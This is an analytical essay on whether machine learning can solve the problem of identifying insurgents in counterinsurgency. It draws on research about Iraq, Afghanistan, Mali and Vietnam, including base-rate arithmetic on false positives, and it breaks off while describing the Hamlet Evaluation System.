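# Does machine learning solve the information problem in counterinsurgency?

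## The information problem in counterinsurgency and what machine learning offers

An insurgency is a long armed struggle by a non-state group that uses guerrilla methods and hides among civilians. Counterinsurgency is the military and political effort of a government or an occupying power to defeat it. The government side usually has more soldiers, money and weapons but often loses. According to much of the research on these wars, the cause is a shortage of information, since armies could easily kill or arrest the insurgents if they knew who they were.

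Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Its advocates propose it as a solution to the information problem because it can search more phone records, drone video and other data than any staff of analysts could read. But an army with better intelligence may still kill more civilians if it uses the intelligence to strike more often, and it may find more insurgents while losing the cooperation of the people who live beside them. The effects of machine learning on the quality of intelligence, harm to civilians and popular support therefore need to be assessed separately.

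### The identification problem

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls the difficulty of telling insurgents from the civilians they live among the "identification problem." He quotes an American officer on patrol in an Afghan village who estimated that two in ten of the people there wanted to kill him: "You just have to figure out which two." Insurgents are hard to identify because they hide that they are fighters and because residents do not point them out. A man carrying a gun can drop it in a field and start farming. Some residents do not know who the insurgents are, but many more know and keep quiet out of sympathy or fear.

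Governments can spend enormous effort and money when they don't know who or where the insurgents are. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made any contact with insurgents. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. Insurgents are weak once the government identifies them, but they also struggle to identify informers, who hide in the same population. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action.

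Kalyvas argues that information decides so much because deterrence depends on it. Selective violence is force aimed at particular people for what they have done. It gives residents a reason to stay away from the insurgents, because those who stay away are safe. When an army instead shells a village or arrests all its young men, obedience becomes almost as dangerous as resistance, and people turn to whichever side can protect them. Indiscriminate violence therefore tends to backfire, except where the army is so much stronger than the rebels that they can protect nobody. Kalyvas's article *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* argues that armies still use it mainly because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. Over time, most armies move towards selection. Even the German army in occupied Greece, after reprisals that killed more than 1,300 villagers in December 1943, ordered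 its commanders to seize the actual perpetrators first and take reprisals only second. It never carried the order out fully, but the Greek auxiliaries it recruited the next year brought local knowledge that German soldiers lacked.

Selecting individuals requires detailed information about them, and Kalyvas identifies three sources. The first is material evidence, such as photographs and captured documents. The second is coercion, including torture, blackmail and long detention, which often produces false confessions. The third is what people choose to tell, which Kalyvas considers the most common source and probably the most effective. A tip is information about insurgents that a resident chooses to give to government or foreign forces. But people also denounce neighbours to settle private quarrels, and false denunciations are common. Tips are also scarcest where they are most needed, because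 residents who inform risk revenge. They come mainly where one side is strong enough to protect informers, and Kalyvas expects none where the two sides are evenly matched.

Phone records and drone video belong to the first of these sources, material evidence, which Kalyvas judged hard to interpret and "of limited value in contested zones." The case for machine learning is that this judgement is out of date. With enough data and computing power, the argument goes, material evidence can now replace tips, and with little enough effort to make selective targeting the easy choice.

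Even someone who accepts that claim has reason for caution, because in Kalyvas's theory people are deterred by their belief that the army knows who did what. An army can sustain that belief despite a fair number of mistakes, provided that it has visible local agents, avoids blatant errors and keeps its informers secret. This seems to imply that an accurate list in a distant headquarters deters nobody until residents can see that the people on it were chosen for a reason.

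### Mechanized armies and lost wars

The theory explains why information should matter, and *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) is a prominent attempt to show that it has mattered across two centuries of war. The paper covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and with rebels who fought as guerrillas. Great powers won about 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% after it, while other states' win rate fell from 80% to 33%. These percentages count a war as won only if the insurgents got no political concessions, so a draw, in which the state met some of their demands, counts as a loss.

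Lyall and Wilson explain the reversal by a change in how armies supply themselves. Nineteenth-century armies foraged, buying, requisitioning or looting food from the people around them. This was often brutal, but it taught them the local languages and quarrels and the names of people who might collaborate. After 1917 armies came to depend on vehicles, which need crews, mechanics, and fuel and spare parts from far away. That left fewer soldiers to go out on foot, and those soldiers lived on large, isolated bases. With little contact with residents, armies lacked local knowledge, a condition Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation."

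To test this, Lyall and Wilson took 167 wars that began after 1917 and sorted the states' armies into four levels of mechanization, based on the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle the year before the war. The least mechanized armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized had between 11 and 108. Moving from the lowest level to the highest was associated with a fall of about 50% in the expected probability of victory, with a wide 95% interval of 7% to 89%. The result held up when they allowed for differences between decades and regions, and for countries with unusually good or bad records. A cruder comparison of wars since 1945 points the same way. States that deployed more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and states that did not won 41 of 103.

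This is weaker evidence that better information would win wars than it first appears, because the data on the 286 cases include no direct measure of information. Lyall and Wilson use the number of vehicles as a proxy, but vehicles also change an army's firepower, its dependence on roads and the number of infantry it can field, any of which could affect the outcome. The evidence connecting vehicles to ignorance comes from a comparison of two American divisions in Iraq, which Lyall and Wilson themselves describe as suggestive. One other result supports their argument. After 1945, governments did worse where people in the conflict area spoke more languages, and language barriers hinder learning from residents more directly than vehicles do.

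In the same statistical models, factors that have little to do with information have large effects. Insurgents who had both material aid from abroad and a sanctuary in a neighbouring country cut the government's expected probability of victory by 87%, compared with insurgents who had neither. Being a foreign occupier cut it by 59%. These estimates are rough. The interval around the first extends to 119%, which is impossible because a probability cannot fall by more than 100%. The occupier effect also loses statistical significance once the model allows for countries with unusual records, while the effect of outside support does not. Still, a program that identifies insurgents within a population does not close a border or change the fact that an army is foreign. Mechanization alone explains very little of the variation in who won (an R² of 0.02, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the full model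 reaches only 0.11. Even a complete cure for information starvation would therefore leave most of the differences between won and lost wars in place.

Another difficulty with reading the study as an argument for better sensors is that, in Lyall and Wilson's account, contact with residents yields more than information. Soldiers who live in a neighbourhood share its dangers, can protect people who help them, and get a sense of whom to believe. Software might supply some of the information, but it is hard to see how it would protect the people who help.

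### The argument over mechanization

Later research has made the finding less secure than its fame implies. Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, found that civil wars lasted longer when government forces were more mechanized, which fits the original theory. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, tested an intermediate step in that theory. If mechanized armies cannot tell insurgents from civilians, they should kill more civilians. Using data from 1989 to 2016, Mehrl examined changes within each conflict as the government's army acquired or lost armoured vehicles. These changes had no clear relation to the number of civilians that government forces deliberately killed, to civilian deaths in combat, or to the ratio of civilians to rebels killed. Rebels, however, killed more civilians as the army they faced became more mechanized.

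Mehrl interprets the null result as two effects cancelling out. Armour reduces the information an army gets, but it also helps the army win battles, and because civilians drift towards the side that seems to be winning, the army has less need to coerce them. That is possible, but the estimates for government killings are very imprecise, and a null result with wide margins of error would also be expected if mechanization had no effect on information. Mehrl lists a 2010 article by Smith and Toronto as rejecting the mechanization thesis outright.

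Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, found that mechanized units in Iraq caused significantly fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. The data track American and British forces down to the battalion, by district and month, from 2004 to 2008 (Van Wie, *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*). The proposed explanation is that a crew behind armour has time to think, a commander who can check the target before anyone fires, and a stabilized gun that hits what the gunner aims at, while a foot patrol under fire shoots back at once at wherever the shots seem to come from. Local knowledge plays no part in this explanation. If it is right, some civilian deaths that look like the result of poor intelligence happen because soldiers under fire lack the time and composure to check their targets, and a better list of suspects would not have prevented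 them.

In an earlier article, *Troops or Tanks?*, Van Wie and Walden (2022) argue that how commanders use their forces matters more than how many vehicles they have. Their main example is an American armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when the city saw close to a hundred insurgent attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to clear the insurgents out, then set up twelve outposts and sent more of its soldiers out on foot, and violence fell steadily over nine months. This account corrects Lyall and Wilson but keeps their central idea. Having tanks did not stop the brigade from gathering information, but in Van Wie's account, information from civilians still became decisive once the heavy fighting was over.

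### Whether information decides these wars at all

In *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017), Hazelton argues that a government does not have to separate insurgents from civilians, though everyone discussed so far agrees that it gains by doing so. She argues against the doctrine of the 2006 American counterinsurgency manual, which holds that a government wins by reforming itself, earning popular support and taking great care not to harm civilians. Under her "coercion theory", a government has to do three things instead. It makes small concessions to rival elites, such as warlords and traditional rulers, who bring it fighters and information. It uses brute force to control civilians, so that food and money stop reaching the insurgents. And it uses force on the insurgents until they are unable or unwilling to continue.

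Malaya, where Britain fought a communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960, is the textbook success of the gentler doctrine. Hazelton's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, instead describes British forces burning down communities and forcing about half a million civilians into camps that controlled their movements, food and medical care. They deported more than 30,000 people and held 34,000 without trial for longer than 28 days. In her reading, the government won without ever gaining popular support. She makes a similar argument about El Salvador and Dhofar, in Oman, and *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton, 2021) extends it to further cases, including the Greek Civil War and the Huk rebellion in the Philippines.

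Information still plays a part in this theory, but it comes from different people and matters less. The government buys it from a few powerful men. A camp that rations food cuts off food to the insurgents outside, whether or not the guards know which inmates sympathise with them. Mass control of this kind substitutes for identifying insurgents. If Hazelton is right, a machine that identified insurgents perfectly would spare a great many civilians but might do little to change who wins.

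Hazelton chose campaigns commonly regarded as successes, so her cases can show that governments won while brutalising civilians, but not that brutality separates winners from losers. The United States used plenty of indiscriminate force in Vietnam and lost. El Salvador's war ended in a peace agreement, which would probably count as a draw under Lyall and Wilson's rules. Hazelton's cases considerably weaken the claim that popular support is necessary. They provide less support for the claim that force against civilians is a sound way to win, and Kalyvas's exception for steep imbalances of power may cover several of them.

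### Three tasks for machine learning

Machine learning for counterinsurgency covers at least three different things, though people who recommend it often talk about it as one. The three differ in how directly they address the identification problem.

The first application is recognising objects in images. Analysts label thousands of pictures (truck, building, person), and a program adjusts itself until its labels match theirs. It then marks the same kinds of object in new video. Anyone can check a label by looking at the frame. The program finds a man on a roof faster than an analyst would, but this doesn't show whether he is an insurgent or a civilian repairing the roof.

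Scoring people addresses the identification problem most directly. The program receives data about individuals and gives each a number for how closely they resemble known insurgents. A common input is phone metadata, the record of who called whom, when and from where, without the content of the calls. Another is a pattern of life, the record of a person's routine movements and contacts. The examples from which the program learns are less reliable than labelled pictures of trucks, because the list of "known insurgents" comes from earlier intelligence and includes any errors and grudges that went into it. Behaviour is also a poor guide to allegiance in a war zone. Kalyvas cites a Vietnamese village where a farmer might play the exploited peasant at a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning, watched by each side in turn.

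Attack forecasting uses past incidents and conditions such as the season to predict where and when violence will occur. The predictions are comparatively easy to check, because a bomb going off in a district is an observable event. A commander can use a good forecast to decide where to send patrols, but not to identify individuals.

The optimists' case begins with an excess of data. The Defense Science Board's *Counterinsurgency (COIN) Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR) Operations* (2011), written to advise the Pentagon, described a "crisis" in processing brought on by a "deluge of sensor data," with aircraft collecting more than anyone could examine. On a podcast of the Modern War Institute at West Point, Anshu Roy and Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who once commanded the international force in Afghanistan, argue that more sensors have left governments with information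 overload. They say AI can combine the data into something that, in the Institute's summary, "illuminates and even predicts insurgent activity," though both acknowledge that this brings challenges. Roy has a commercial interest in the answer, as the founder of a company whose AI platform several government agencies use.

Al Nahyan (2019) makes a more specific version of this argument in a student paper at the US Marine Corps University, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location*. Al Nahyan points out that human analysts tire and that insurgent leaders move on before anyone has finished identifying them, and argues that machines would reduce harm to civilians by working faster and without rest. The paper supports this conclusion with reasoning but does not test it. It also fails to distinguish two kinds of harm that have different remedies.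 Misidentification means striking or detaining civilians in the belief that they are insurgents, and better recognition could reduce it. Collateral harm falls on civilians near a correctly identified target, and it depends more on the size of the bomb and the timing of the strike than on identification.

*Wars of None* (Meserole 2018), an essay reviewing two books on technology and war, takes the optimists' reasoning to its limit. It describes two strategies for getting information from civilians, one by persuasion and the other by violence. A third, which it calls "big brother," "may bypass civilians altogether," because a state with enough cameras and computing power could recognise and track everyone. The essay presents this as one possible future, in which AI favours large, centralised states, alongside another in which cheap drones and free software help insurgents. Even in the first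 future, knowing who everyone is and where they went would not reveal whose side they are on. The state would also have to protect its sensors, which it may be unable to do in contested areas. The Taliban and Boko Haram have both repeatedly attacked mobile phone towers.

Sceptics reply that faster processing of drone video gives an army more of the kind of information it already had. Lyall and Wilson wrote that there are "no technological shortcuts" to the kind of knowledge soldiers gain by patrolling on foot. Although the Defense Science Board worried about unprocessed data, it also found that officials thought too much about airborne sensors and too little about the society on the ground. In 2009 the Defense Department accounted for 62% of the requirements for open-source intelligence and 3% of the funding.

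### The arithmetic of looking for a few people among many

Calculation can address part of this dispute. Four quantities describe any system that flags people as insurgents. The base rate, *b*, is the share of insurgents in the population being searched. Recall, *r*, is the share of insurgents that the system flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of non-insurgents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are insurgents, and it matters most to the people flagged.

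In a population of *N* people there are *bN* insurgents, of whom the system flags *rbN*. There are (1 − *b*)*N* others, of whom it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Precision is the first group of flagged people divided by both groups together, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In a hypothetical province of 1,000,000 people, 2,000 are insurgents, a base rate of 0.2%. A system with 90% recall would flag 1,800 of them. The number of other people it flags depends on its false positive rate.

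| False positive rate | Insurgents flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 998 | 64% |
| 0.02% | 1,800 | about 200 | 90% |

The system in the first row classifies about 99% of the province correctly, yet about 85% of the people on its list are not insurgents. This is because innocent people greatly outnumber insurgents. The system wrongly flags 1% of 998,000 innocent people, or 9,980, and correctly flags 90% of 2,000 insurgents, or 1,800. Catching every insurgent at the same false positive rate would raise precision only from about 15% to 17%.

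The base rate makes a much bigger difference. If two people in ten really were insurgents, as the officer in the Afghan village guessed, about 96% of the people flagged by the system in the first row would be insurgents. Armies seldom search populations with so many insurgents, but they can narrow the search. If tips and patrols direct attention to a group of 20,000 people, of whom 1,000 are insurgents, the same system flags 900 insurgents and 190 others, a precision of 83%, but misses the insurgents outside the group. In this example, local knowledge improves the list's precision more than a tenfold improvement in the software does. The real gain would probably be smaller, because insurgents' cousins, shopkeepers and drivers call the same numbers and visit the same houses, so a program is more likely to mistake them for insurgents than to mistake a stranger across the province for one.

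All of this assumes that the army knows its own error rates. To measure the false positive rate, it needs confirmed civilians. Among 1,000 of them, the system in the first row would wrongly flag about ten and the system in the second row about one, so a small test cannot distinguish a list that is mostly wrong from one that is mostly right. To measure recall, the army needs confirmed insurgents, and the ones it has already caught may not resemble the ones it hasn't caught.

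At 15% precision, the list finds insurgents about 76 times as often as picking people at random in the same province, which would find one in 500 tries. It could be useful to an intelligence officer deciding whose file to open next, but an army that struck everyone on it would hit more than five other people for each insurgent. How the list is used depends on the checks that follow a flag and on the targeting rules, which set how certain the force must be about a target and how many expected civilian deaths it will accept before it strikes.

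## Iraq: what soldiers learned from residents, and how civilian deaths affected it

The war that followed the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the best-measured case of soldiers getting information from residents. The United States and its allies, known as the Coalition, recorded attacks by place and time. A non-profit organisation counted civilian deaths, and headquarters staff kept weekly totals of useful tips. The tips came from people, not machine learning, so they give an idea of what software would have to replace or add to.

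### Two divisions in northern Iraq

Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanized unit in the US Army, with about 10 soldiers per vehicle. The 101st Airborne had about 68 soldiers per vehicle, and most of its vehicles had no armour.

The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. Between 40 and 90 of them included Iraqi forces, who spoke the language. The task force built around the 4th had 35,000 soldiers to the 101st's 20,000 but averaged only 169 patrols a day, and its soldiers stayed in their vehicles on most of them. Soldiers of the 101st also gave out the number of an anonymous tip line as they walked. The division received no tips in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and about 370 a week by January 2004.

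These tips allowed the 101st to raid particular houses for weapons or for people residents had named. It arrested an average of 11 people a day. The 4th arrested 33 a day and nearly 10,000 over its tour, more than any other division in Iraq. The Army's inspector general concluded that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not work out who mattered. A Defense Department official estimated that 80% of the prisoners taken by the division's artillery brigade had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. If that is right, the precision of the brigade's arrests was at most 20%.

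Insurgents attacked the 101st about five times a day, compared with an average of about 25 for American divisions in Iraq. The 4th had the highest rate. But the 101st lost 84 soldiers, while the 4th lost 34. Lyall and Wilson see a trade-off, since soldiers on foot learn more but are easier to kill.

Lyall and Wilson treat the comparison as only suggestive, with good reason. The 4th's area included Tikrit, the birthplace of Saddam Hussein and home to many of his generals, while the 101st's included Kurdish areas, where there was little fighting throughout the war. Some of the difference in attacks was probably due to the areas themselves. The tip counts cover only the 101st, so they allow no comparison with the 4th. The interviews and survey responses came from only 25 soldiers and marines. The commanders also made different choices. David Petraeus, who led the 101st, courted tribal leaders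 and reorganised his staff around intelligence, while the 4th's commander, Raymond Odierno, said his division "came in very hard." Van Wie and Walden would point out that a commander with tanks could have chosen a different approach from Odierno's.

The city of Sharqat is a somewhat fairer comparison, because a river ran through it and each division was responsible for one side. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th occasionally drove through the western half. Lawlessness and insurgent activity grew in the west, and the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the whole city. The occupation authorities refused because they feared setting a precedent.

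Officers of the 101st also noticed that tips became scarcer towards the end of their tour. Residents expected them to leave and did not yet trust the division that would replace them, so they cut their ties to avoid exposure. Residents still knew as much about the insurgents, but telling anyone had become more dangerous.

### Why residents inform

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter turned this kind of calculation into a formal theory in 2011. Its three players are insurgents, the government (with any foreign allies) and residents. The insurgents and the government act first, at the same time. Insurgents choose how much violence to use, and some of it hurts residents. The government chooses how much force to use, which also hurts residents. It also chooses how much to spend on services, such as local aid projects, which benefit residents if the government gains control. Residents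 then decide whether to inform on the insurgents.

In a simplified version of the theory, a resident informs when

*h*ᵢ + *s* > *h*ᵍ + *c*

Here *h*ᵢ is the harm that insurgents do to residents, *h*ᵍ is the harm that government forces do to them, and *s* is the gain the resident expects from government control, including services and political preference. The harm the resident expects from reprisal is *c*, which depends on how likely the insurgents are to find out and what they would do.

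Tips allow the government to arrest or kill insurgents selectively, so the insurgents try to stay below the level of harm at which people start informing. Rearranging the inequality gives that level as *h*ᵍ + *c* − *s*, the theory's "noncooperation constraint." When soldiers kill more civilians, *h*ᵍ rises and the insurgents can be more violent before anyone informs on them, but they have to be less violent if informing becomes safer, because *c* falls.

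By the same reasoning, intelligence that does not come from residents should bring in more tips if better targeting lowers *h*ᵍ, but not if the army strikes so much more often that *h*ᵍ rises.

The theory assumes that residents have useful information, that they blame the side that did the harm, and that the government can act on what they tell it. Hazelton's cases show that a government may also win by controlling people who would never willingly help it. But researchers can test the theory's predictions, and much of the data for doing so has come from Iraq.

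### Attacks after civilian deaths

If civilian deaths change what people tell soldiers, they should also change the number of attacks that follow. Condra and Shapiro tested this in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), using weekly data for each of Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. They took data on 168,730 insurgent attacks from Coalition records and on civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, which compiles media reports and hospital and morgue figures. They separated deaths caused by the Coalition from deaths that insurgents caused while attacking Coalition or Iraqi government targets, and put sectarian murders and killings meant to intimidate in other categories. The count of Coalition killings does not separate civilians who were misidentified from those killed as collateral harm.

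The main difficulty is that heavy fighting produces both civilian deaths and further attacks, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. But once a fight has started, whether civilians die depends largely on chance, such as whether someone is standing at the window when a bomb goes off. Condra and Shapiro use this chance variation by comparing the change in attacks from one week to the next with the change in civilian deaths the week before, allowing for different trends in Sunni, Shia, Kurdish and mixed areas. The data give this approach some support. The number of attacks in a district was strongly correlated with the number the week before (0.95), but the number of deaths the Coalition caused was almost uncorrelated from week to week (0.04).

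Attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Each civilian death caused by the Coalition predicted 0.0027 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week, and each one caused by insurgents predicted 0.017 fewer. In a district of average size, with about 277,000 people, that amounts to one extra attack for every 134 civilians the Coalition killed and one fewer for every 21 the insurgents killed.

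Condra and Shapiro also used a second method, which compared only district-weeks with similar recent histories of attacks. With this method, each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents, about sixty times the first estimate. A typical Coalition incident killed two civilians, which would mean roughly 0.9 extra attacks in an average district. The fall in attacks after insurgents killed civilians was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The two estimates need not match, because the second method drops many district-weeks, including a large number of quiet ones. But they differ so much that the study is much better evidence that Coalition killings led to more attacks than it is of how many more.

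The effects also varied by place. With the first method, they were clear only in mixed districts, where no group made up more than two-thirds of the population, and came mainly from the more urban districts. With the second, the rise after Coalition killings was largest in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

These findings don't directly show that residents changed what they told soldiers, because the data don't include tips. Attacks might rise after soldiers kill civilians because angry relatives join the insurgents, and fall after insurgents kill civilians because the insurgents hold back until the anger fades. But the types of attack give some support to the theory that tips explain the changes. Both effects appeared for shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours can see insurgents preparing, but not for mortars and rockets, which insurgents can fire from far away.

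Condra and Shapiro also found that future civilian deaths did not predict present attacks, which makes it less likely that a shared trend drove both. Another of their tests, however, gave them some reason to worry that the Coalition killed more civilians when it already expected more attacks. Two years earlier, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) had reported a reaction to civilian deaths in Afghanistan but "no evidence of a similar reaction" in Iraq. Shapiro co-wrote both papers, so the Iraqi result may depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

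### Counting the tips

Data on tips were secret until the American military declassified a set of briefing charts. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2021) used these charts to reconstruct the weekly number of useful tips in 13 provinces between June 2007 and July 2008. These provinces had about 99% of the recorded fighting.

Many of the tips came through a national hotline, which residents reached by dialling 130. The Coalition set it up in January 2005 on the model of a British Army line in Northern Ireland, and police officers from Northern Ireland helped train the Iraqi operators. There were also between 30 and 60 local lines, and some residents sent emails or spoke to soldiers and police directly. Shaver and Shapiro's 2016 working paper describes how many false and abusive calls the operators had to sort through. The lines received more than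 5,000 calls a day at one point, and three-quarters of them were harassment or death threats. In Basra, false and nuisance calls outnumbered genuine ones by 10 to 1 on some days and by 240 to 1 on others.

Operators could hang up on death threats, but they could not easily tell a false accusation against a neighbour from a true one. Staff therefore followed up on tips and recorded whether they led to an arrest, a weapons find or a prevented attack. Shaver and Shapiro count only the tips that staff classed as useful, a median of 24 per province per week. One counterintelligence unit reported that tips provided 80% of its human sources and prompted all of its operations. One tip led to more than 450 anti-tank mines. But the charts do not show how many "useful" tips named the wrong person, so readers cannot calculate the precision of this intelligence from them.

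Shaver and Shapiro used much the same method as the earlier study, comparing changes in tips with changes in civilian deaths the week before. In their main published estimate, each civilian killed by insurgents led to about 0.2 more useful tips. When they gave some provinces more weight than others, each civilian killed by insurgents led to 0.24 more tips, and each one killed by Coalition forces led to 0.64 fewer. The drop after Coalition killings was statistically significant only in the weighted estimate. The 2016 working paper had reported larger effects, with about 0.5 more tips for each civilian killed by insurgents and 0.8 fewer for each one killed by Coalition forces.

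The published effects are small, though a single tip can matter a great deal if it leads to a bomb factory. In weeks when insurgents killed civilians, the median number killed was four, which predicts about one extra tip across a whole province. The Coalition killed an average of 1.7 civilians per province each week, which on the weighted estimate would mean about one fewer tip.

It makes sense that Coalition killings would have the larger effect, because keeping quiet was safer than informing. Residents who were angry with the Coalition could simply say nothing, as most people did anyway. Acting on anger at the insurgents meant phoning in a tip, and insurgents at improvised checkpoints sometimes looked through people's call records. They would almost certainly torture and kill anyone they caught informing.

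This is more direct evidence for the theory than a count of attacks, but it doesn't show why people informed. They may have wanted revenge, or changed their minds about which side would look after them. Shaver and Shapiro can rule out one explanation, that people stay indoors after violence and see less to report, because that would reduce tips whichever side did the killing. The data are by province, and the median province has about a million people, so many residents may never have heard of the deaths. The figures also cover only one year late in the war, after many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq.

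For the theory to work, tips also have to improve military operations. Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, using Afghan military records from 2006 to 2014. Their measure of tips excludes anything the military learned by monitoring insurgents' communications. Each insurgent attack that harmed civilians led to about 0.18 more tips in the district the following week, or one extra tip for every five or six attacks. More tips predicted more arrests, raids on safe houses and discoveries of weapons. When tips about roadside bombs rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between weeks and districts), soldiers found about 11% more bombs.

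Wright and colleagues could not obtain detailed records of civilians harmed by government and foreign forces, so they used surveys of 86,524 Afghans. People who thought the government took too little care to avoid harming civilians were about 9 percentage points less likely to say they would be "very likely" to report a roadside bomb. People who thought the same of the insurgents were 11 points more likely to say this about reporting a bomb. Survey answers are not actual tips, and people who already disliked the government may have been more willing to accuse it of carelessness, but the results are consistent with the Iraqi data.

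### Mobile phones and the risk of informing

Mobile phones make informing safer because residents can call or text from somewhere private instead of meeting a soldier. The army can also track phones and intercept calls and texts. But insurgents can use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs. Some insurgents in Iraq evidently thought phones helped them more than they hurt them, since they generally spared the network and threatened companies that were slow to put up towers. The Taliban, by contrast, attacked phone towers or forced companies to switch them off at night.

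Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, estimated the net effect of mobile coverage on attacks in Iraq, using 2004 to 2009 records from Zain, the country's largest mobile operator. They first compared 63 districts month by month. In their most demanding model, about two additional new towers in a district (one standard deviation) predicted 1.1 fewer attacks there the next month, a fall of about 10%. The effect faded after about two months.

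Shapiro and Weidmann then compared attacks around each of 1,859 towers for 120 days before and after it went live. Some towers brought coverage to new places, and others only added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell more around the towers that brought new coverage. If the cause were merely that companies built towers in places that were calming down, attacks should have fallen similarly around both kinds. When a tower counted as new if at least half its area had lacked coverage before, the difference was 0.67 attacks every fifteen days, about 40% of the average level. Most of this was a fall in roadside bombings, even though phones gave insurgents new ways to detonate bombs. When the threshold was 90% instead of half, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

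This is fairly good evidence that phone coverage reduced attacks, provided that violence did not determine when towers went up. The network's builders said land disputes and slow officials caused most of the delays, and Shapiro and Weidmann found no consistent relationship between the violence in a district and the date its towers appeared. Construction slowed at the height of the war, but their models account for national trends.

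The evidence about why attacks fell is weaker. Tips from residents and intercepted calls could each explain the result, and they have opposite implications for whether an army should rely on people or machines. Shapiro and Weidmann favour tips. They argue that interception mainly helps against senior insurgents who operate over a wide area, so it should reduce attacks across a district but not specifically around a new tower. Tips should reduce attacks at both scales, and attacks fell at both. The effect also seems to have been largest in Sunni areas, where the Coalition had the most trouble recruiting informers by other means. But intercepting the calls of a man who plants bombs near his home would also reduce attacks near the tower. Data on tips and intercepts around each tower remain secret, so the question is still open, as Shapiro and Weidmann largely acknowledge.

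In Africa, phone coverage seems to have had the opposite effect. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach 2013) found that it substantially increased the probability of violent conflict, and argues that phones help armed groups cooperate and coordinate. With the continent divided into squares 55 kilometres across, new coverage in a square was associated with a rise of 0.5 to 1 percentage points in the probability of a recorded conflict event there the following year.

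Shapiro and Weidmann object that part of this association may come from how attacks are recorded. The African data rely heavily on news reports, and news of an attack travels more easily from a place with phones. Reports also tend to give the nearest city as the location, and cities get phone coverage first. Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that this bias accounts for the whole association. They also suggest that many African governments could do little with a tip, while the Coalition had helicopters, armoured vehicles and precise weapons ready to act on one.

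Results from Afghanistan, where foreign forces had similar advantages, fit that explanation. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence* compares one-kilometre squares where the phone signal was barely usable with squares where it was slightly too weak, often because of a minor feature of the terrain. Attacks were 2 percentage points less likely in the squares with coverage. The contrast with Africa suggests that phones help whichever side can use them better, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

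### Technical collection without local sources in Mali

Russia's Africa Corps in Mali is a recent example of a force that appears to have surveillance technology but few willing informers. The corps, the state-controlled successor to the Wagner mercenary group, supports Mali's military government against JNIM, a coalition of jihadist groups. In *“The Eyes See, the Hands Do”*, a 2026 opinion piece in *Small Wars Journal*, David Heiner and Max Blumenfeld argue that the corps relies on aerial surveillance and other technical collection, and tries to get the rest of its information through violence and intimidation. Residents who fear retaliation do not cooperate, so the Russians and their Malian partners often fail to understand what their sensors pick up.

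The main example is JNIM's fuel blockade of Mali's capital, Bamako. The blockade required large movements of fighters and supplies, which should have been visible from the air, but it still took the government by surprise. Another example is villages in the Mopti region whose leaders negotiated non-aggression pacts with insurgents. In an aerial image, a meeting to negotiate a pact might look like just a gathering of insurgents, and a strike on it would make the survivors even less willing to talk.

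This interpretation comes from two outside analysts, who infer how the Africa Corps gathers intelligence largely from its failures. A shortage of troops or simple brutality might explain those failures just as well. The analysts' casualty figures are also questionable. They attribute about 1,063 civilian deaths in the first ten months of 2024 to Malian and Wagner operations, but a few lines later they attribute 478 civilian deaths that year to the government and its Russian allies.

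Heiner and Blumenfeld do propose using AI software to combine residents' reports with sensor data at an early stage, so that analysts can get more out of the few reports they have. That might have helped the 101st, which had hundreds of tips a week, but it would help a force much less if residents were afraid to talk to it.

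## Vietnam: bombing guided by computer-scored hamlets

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, had used statistical methods to run the Ford Motor Company, and he brought them to the Vietnam War. Staff in the field sent in reports, clerks punched them onto cards, and mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington processed them. One output was a regular security grade for nearly every hamlet in South Vietnam. Air Force planners used the grades to help decide where to bomb the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. The computers followed rules that people had written, so this was not machine learning, but it is an early case of a military using an algorithm to help decide where to use force among civilians.

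### How the computer graded a hamlet

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. According to the National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), it was meant to measure how much security the American and South Vietnamese governments provided to the population. At first, the American adviser in each district used his own judgement to grade every hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).

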